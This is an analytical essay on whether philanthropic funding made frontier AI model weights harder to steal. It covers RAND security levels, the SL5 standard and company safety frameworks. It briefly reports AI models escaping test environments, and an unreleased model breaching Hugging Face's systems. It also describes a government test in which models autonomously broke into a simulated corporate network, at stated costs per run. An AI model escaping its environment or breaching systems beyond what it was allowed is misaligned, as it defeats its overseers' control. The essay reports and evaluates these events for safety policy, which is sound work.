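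Shared standards have a different problem. Every company can use a good standard once it's written, so each has a reason to let another pay for it. This doesn't stop all cooperation, since some companies lent staff to the SL5 Task Force, but lending an engineer for a few days costs much less than paying for the whole project.

Donors can't close the gap in the example by paying for precautions directly. A $25 million subsidy for one precaution at one company would be about ten times what SFF recommended for its four security recipients in 2026. Donors can afford to fund research that makes precautions cheaper, standards that governments or customers can demand, and tests by people outside the company.

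The four SFF grants differ in how much they are likely to add to what others would have funded anyway. Security Level 5's $439,000 supports a public standard that no single company has much reason to pay for. TamperSec and Trustless TEE are developing hardware that companies might eventually buy, but the early research is risky and demand is uncertain. Ulyssean already has private investors and sells to a market that should grow as AI companies spend more on their data centres, so its $338,000 is the most likely of the four to have replaced other funding.

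## What did the money achieve?

Donors very probably helped to produce the scale that AI companies and their critics now use when they talk about security. There is much less evidence that donors made any company's weights harder to steal. A claim of success can rest on any of four steps, and outsiders find each one harder to check than the one before:

1. Somebody publishes the research, standard or design.
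2. A company or government adopts it in writing.
3. The company does what it wrote.
4. Attackers succeed less often, or at greater cost, as a result.

Anyone can confirm the first step with a web search, but to confirm the last step an outsider would need to know how often attackers tried, how often they got in, and how they would have done against the old defences. Companies and intelligence agencies keep nearly all of this secret.

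### What the funders claim

The publication record is good. RAND's two reports, the first version of the SL5 standard and OpenMined's software are all public. It is less clear what the hardware work achieved, since there is little public evidence that anyone has tried to break the prototypes.

Coefficient Giving claims little beyond publication for the work it funded on protecting models. It lists its support for RAND and the Center for a New American Security under "early-stage policy research" and credits both with exploring technical approaches. It doesn't claim that any company adopted their proposals or that any model weights are safer. It makes a stronger claim for Cybench, the set of hacking tests, which it says national AI safety institutes have adopted. Cybench also won a prize funded by another donor, which is some independent evidence of its quality. But Cybench measures how well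 AI can carry out attacks, so the funder's clearest claim of adoption is for work outside the narrow count.

Coefficient Giving argues in the same article that well-targeted philanthropy can "meaningfully reduce worst-case risks from advanced AI". The RAND example doesn't show this, because a list of possible attacks doesn't reduce risk until somebody acts on it. Coefficient Giving also chose its own examples, and the article was meant to attract donors. It does admit one failing, that it was slow to expand its funding of technical safety research.

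### What companies and governments have put in writing

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous abilities in a model to precautions the company should take. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023 and twelve developers later had such a policy. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses RAND's security levels only in its recommendations for all leading developers. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the few specialists able to design new biological weapons, and repeats SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research. For the first kind of model, Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those it already has. For the second, its own plan includes "moonshot" research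 into stopping the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's earlier policy was firmer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research nonprofit GovAI, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required measures in place. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, and GovAI gives RAND's security levels as an example of the measures affected.

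Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It also cited RAND's view that strong protection against states is "currently not possible" and would need help from national security agencies, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the announcement. Anthropic therefore took both the security level it recommends and a reason not to promise it from a report that donors probably helped to fund.

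The change is defensible. If no company can reach a level alone, a company that promises to reach it will have to either halt or break its promise. But a recommendation gives Anthropic a weaker reason to find a way than a firm promise did. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that it has contained the risk. SL4 might then become binding in practice, though that situation may never arise.

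Google DeepMind has moved towards stricter security, at least on paper. It released a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that the company raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. RAND's SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, so the new level seems to aim at much the same attackers. But RAND has published a list of minimum measures for SL3 and not for "2+", so critics have no such list to compare with the company's practice. The analysis welcomes the higher standard but finds that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

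OpenAI bases its rules on what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it won't release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, found that High capability triggered security controls but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability. That gap became urgent in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought its forthcoming system, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a two-page chapter on managing security risks.

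European rules may have lost an explicit reference to RAND. METR publishes a template that companies can use to write a framework consistent with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One version of the template called for security measures that met "at least RAND SL3". By August 2025, METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) said instead that measures "must be robust". The change probably follows the final code, published that July, which requires each company to define the attackers it aims to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The code therefore still matches precautions to attackers but leaves much of the choice to the company. It also requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. Under the definition quoted in the November revision of METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), this means going "beyond best practice", which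 a strict regulator could use to demand more than a company had planned.

American policy requires less. Biden's reporting rules lasted about fifteen months, NIST's analysis of AI data centres is a draft, and its overlays are optional. The September 2026 accord between the White House and six companies is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would set security requirements for weights and infrastructure and let an agency block risky models.

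### Do the companies do what they wrote?

A framework sets out what a company intends, so outsiders can't use it to tell which security level the company has reached. The Institute for Security and Technology says that "Current best practices for frontier AI organizations do not reach SL5," but that would be true of a company at SL2 or at SL4.

The best-known outside assessment doesn't narrow the range much. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by early June. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The institute found that companies' frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. It also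 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

None of the index's 37 indicators is devoted to how well a company protects its weights, so a company could protect them well and still get a poor grade, or the reverse. The Future of Life Institute also funds work in this field, including $1 million towards the 2024 FlexHEG round, but an outside panel assigned the grades.

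Better evidence is scarce because, according to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders "lack reliable ways" to tell whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. On their four-step scale of assurance, the best current assessments reach only the lowest step, where assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest step, and the top two steps aren't yet feasible. A company that had reached SL4 would therefore have trouble proving it to the public at present.

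Anthropic's promised reviews only partly solve this problem. The company says it will commission an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer will check only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not how well they worked. Such a reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time without learning whether a spy could copy the weights. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, describes such evaluators as outsiders with access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026). They might be able to judge the company's security, if their task includes it and they can publish what they find.

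Companies sometimes give up time or convenience for security. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. OpenAI says it monitors every application in which Astra acts as an agent, including during training and testing, and that its monitors can trigger a security response. These examples are evidence of effort, but they don't show how much protection it provided or that donors had anything to do with it.

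The known failures are mostly escapes by AI models rather than thefts of weights. Before OpenAI announced its new rules in August 2026, one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, models from other leading developers had also escaped their test environments. SL5's isolation might also help to prevent such escapes, but these happened before anyone had the isolated facilities.

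RAND's examples of leaked models, from Meta and Mistral, predate its 2024 report, so they can't show whether security improved afterwards. A lack of newly reported thefts would also prove little, because a state that stole a model would have good reason to use it secretly.

### Are attacks any harder?

Even a company that carries out every measure on RAND's list could become easier to attack if attackers improve faster. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) gave the clearest sign yet of how fast they might improve. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security controls than the networks in the institute's earlier tests. The institute had deliberately left a way into those earlier networks but left none into Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own.

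Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The median cost of a successful run was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and expected it to remain difficult for some time.

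The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses in public versions. Automated controls protected the network, but no security team was watching it, so the test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, although they had no passwords. On the other hand, the institute considers the results a minimum, because the models can probably do more than the test could measure.

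At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker would pay for five runs. This doesn't mean that an amateur can now rob an AI company, because the model's public version has safeguards, a real company has guards and security staff, and Zero Energy was smaller than most corporate networks. But RAND graded attackers by people, time and money, assuming that skill is expensive, and a model that does original security research for $168 weakens that assumption. A company that met RAND's SL2 benchmark in 2024 and has changed nothing since may no longer stop the attackers that SL2 describes.

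Cheap attempts can cancel out real improvements in defence. Suppose that an attacker can afford 5 independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Now suppose that better defences halve the chance per attempt to 5%, while AI lets the attacker try 20 times for the same money:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The company is now more likely to lose its weights, even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed. Without the improvement, 20 attempts with a 10% chance each would give the attacker an 88% chance of stealing them. In this invented example, the security spending did a lot of good, but someone who compared only the number of thefts before and after would conclude that it had failed. Defenders can use AI too, so in practice either side could gain the advantage.

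The test also strengthens the case for protecting model weights. A thief who copied a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would have something close to the version the institute tested, and could use it to attack other companies.

### Would there be a shared scale without the donors?

Of the donors' successes, RAND's security levels have the strongest evidence behind them. Anthropic and METR have used the levels by name, Google DeepMind has built on one of them, and the SL5 Task Force is named after another. This evidence does not rely on a funder's description of its own work.

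But companies were already grading their precautions. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, months before RAND's final report, used a scale of "AI Safety Levels". Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, included security tiers, and Google DeepMind (2025) later wrote that it had since "drawn on wider research" to develop them. RAND's interim report came out in 2023, so it could have influenced even the first version of Google DeepMind's framework. Anthropic also had its own reasons to care about security. *Security controls including securing model weights* describes Anthropic as a consistent advocate of stronger cybersecurity at leading AI companies and says the company wants to encourage government action.

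Without RAND's report, each company would probably have had its own tiers of security. Critics would have found it harder to compare Google DeepMind's "2+" with Anthropic's "SL4", because the two numbers would have come from unrelated scales. Another organisation, perhaps NIST or an industry body, could have written a common scale, but few could have arranged RAND's access to both company staff and government specialists. The money most likely led to a shared scale a year or more earlier, assuming RAND couldn't have paid for the report from other funds.

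A shared scale is useful only if somebody holds companies to it, and so far companies have been free to recommend a level without committing to it, or to modify a level and rename it. The scale donors paid for describes the gap between what companies do and what they should do, which has made retreats such as Anthropic's easier to see.

### Will SL5 be ready by 2028 or 2029?

In its first year, the SL5 Task Force published a partial standard and attracted advisers from the leading companies, which is a lot for a small team. But companies have to do most of the remaining work, including the slowest parts.

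AI companies' written policies don't suggest that they have seriously started work on SL5. The task force expects companies close to automating AI research to use SL5 first, but Anthropic recommends only SL4 for that situation and doesn't promise to adopt even that unilaterally. Letting engineers advise a task force shows that a company is interested, but it costs much less than ordering a shielded building. Unless companies or governments commit to construction soon, the 2028 date looks unlikely to be met.

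Some of this work would have gone ahead without the task force. Anthropic's "moonshot" projects have a similar purpose, though the company might not publish the results. NIST was already working on its less demanding guidance. The task force's most distinctive contribution is a set of detailed controls that any company, supplier or official can read. Even if the first version proves valuable, the donors to SFF's 2026 round can probably claim credit only for the work that follows it.

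The work would still have some value if the date were missed. A company can require two people to approve any operation on the weights, or keep unreviewed code away from the weights, long before it has an SL5 building. Such measures could help it get from SL3 to SL4. A fair test in 2029 would therefore include how many of the controls companies had installed, as well as whether any company could switch to SL5.

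### What would government and commercial pressure have produced alone?

Several results that funders might be tempted to claim probably needed little or no help from them.

| Result | Likely without donors? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of weights against amateurs and ordinary criminals | Yes | Companies want to protect an expensive asset |
| Tests of how well AI can hack | Yes | Governments build their own, including Zero Energy |
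| Federal guidance on securing AI data centres | Yes | The AI Action Plan called for it |
| External audits under the White House accord | Probably | Political pressure |
| OpenAI's new safety rules | Yes | A breach, and a more capable model |
| A common scale of attackers and defences | Probably, but later | Each company could write its own |
| A public draft of controls for SL5 | Probably not by 2026 | No single company gains enough to pay for it |
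| Open designs for tamper-resistant hardware | Mostly not | Customers don't yet demand them |

Competition may also spread good practice. Amodei writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. If so, one company with strong security could lead others to improve theirs without charitable money. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and the retreat from pause pledges across four companies shows that competition can also weaken good practice.

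Audits are the hardest of these results to attribute to the funding. Brundage and colleagues argued for them in January 2026, with support from donors, and the accord followed in September. Their work may have given officials a ready-made idea, but no public evidence links it to the accord, and the Hugging Face breach between those dates gave the White House a strong separate reason to act.
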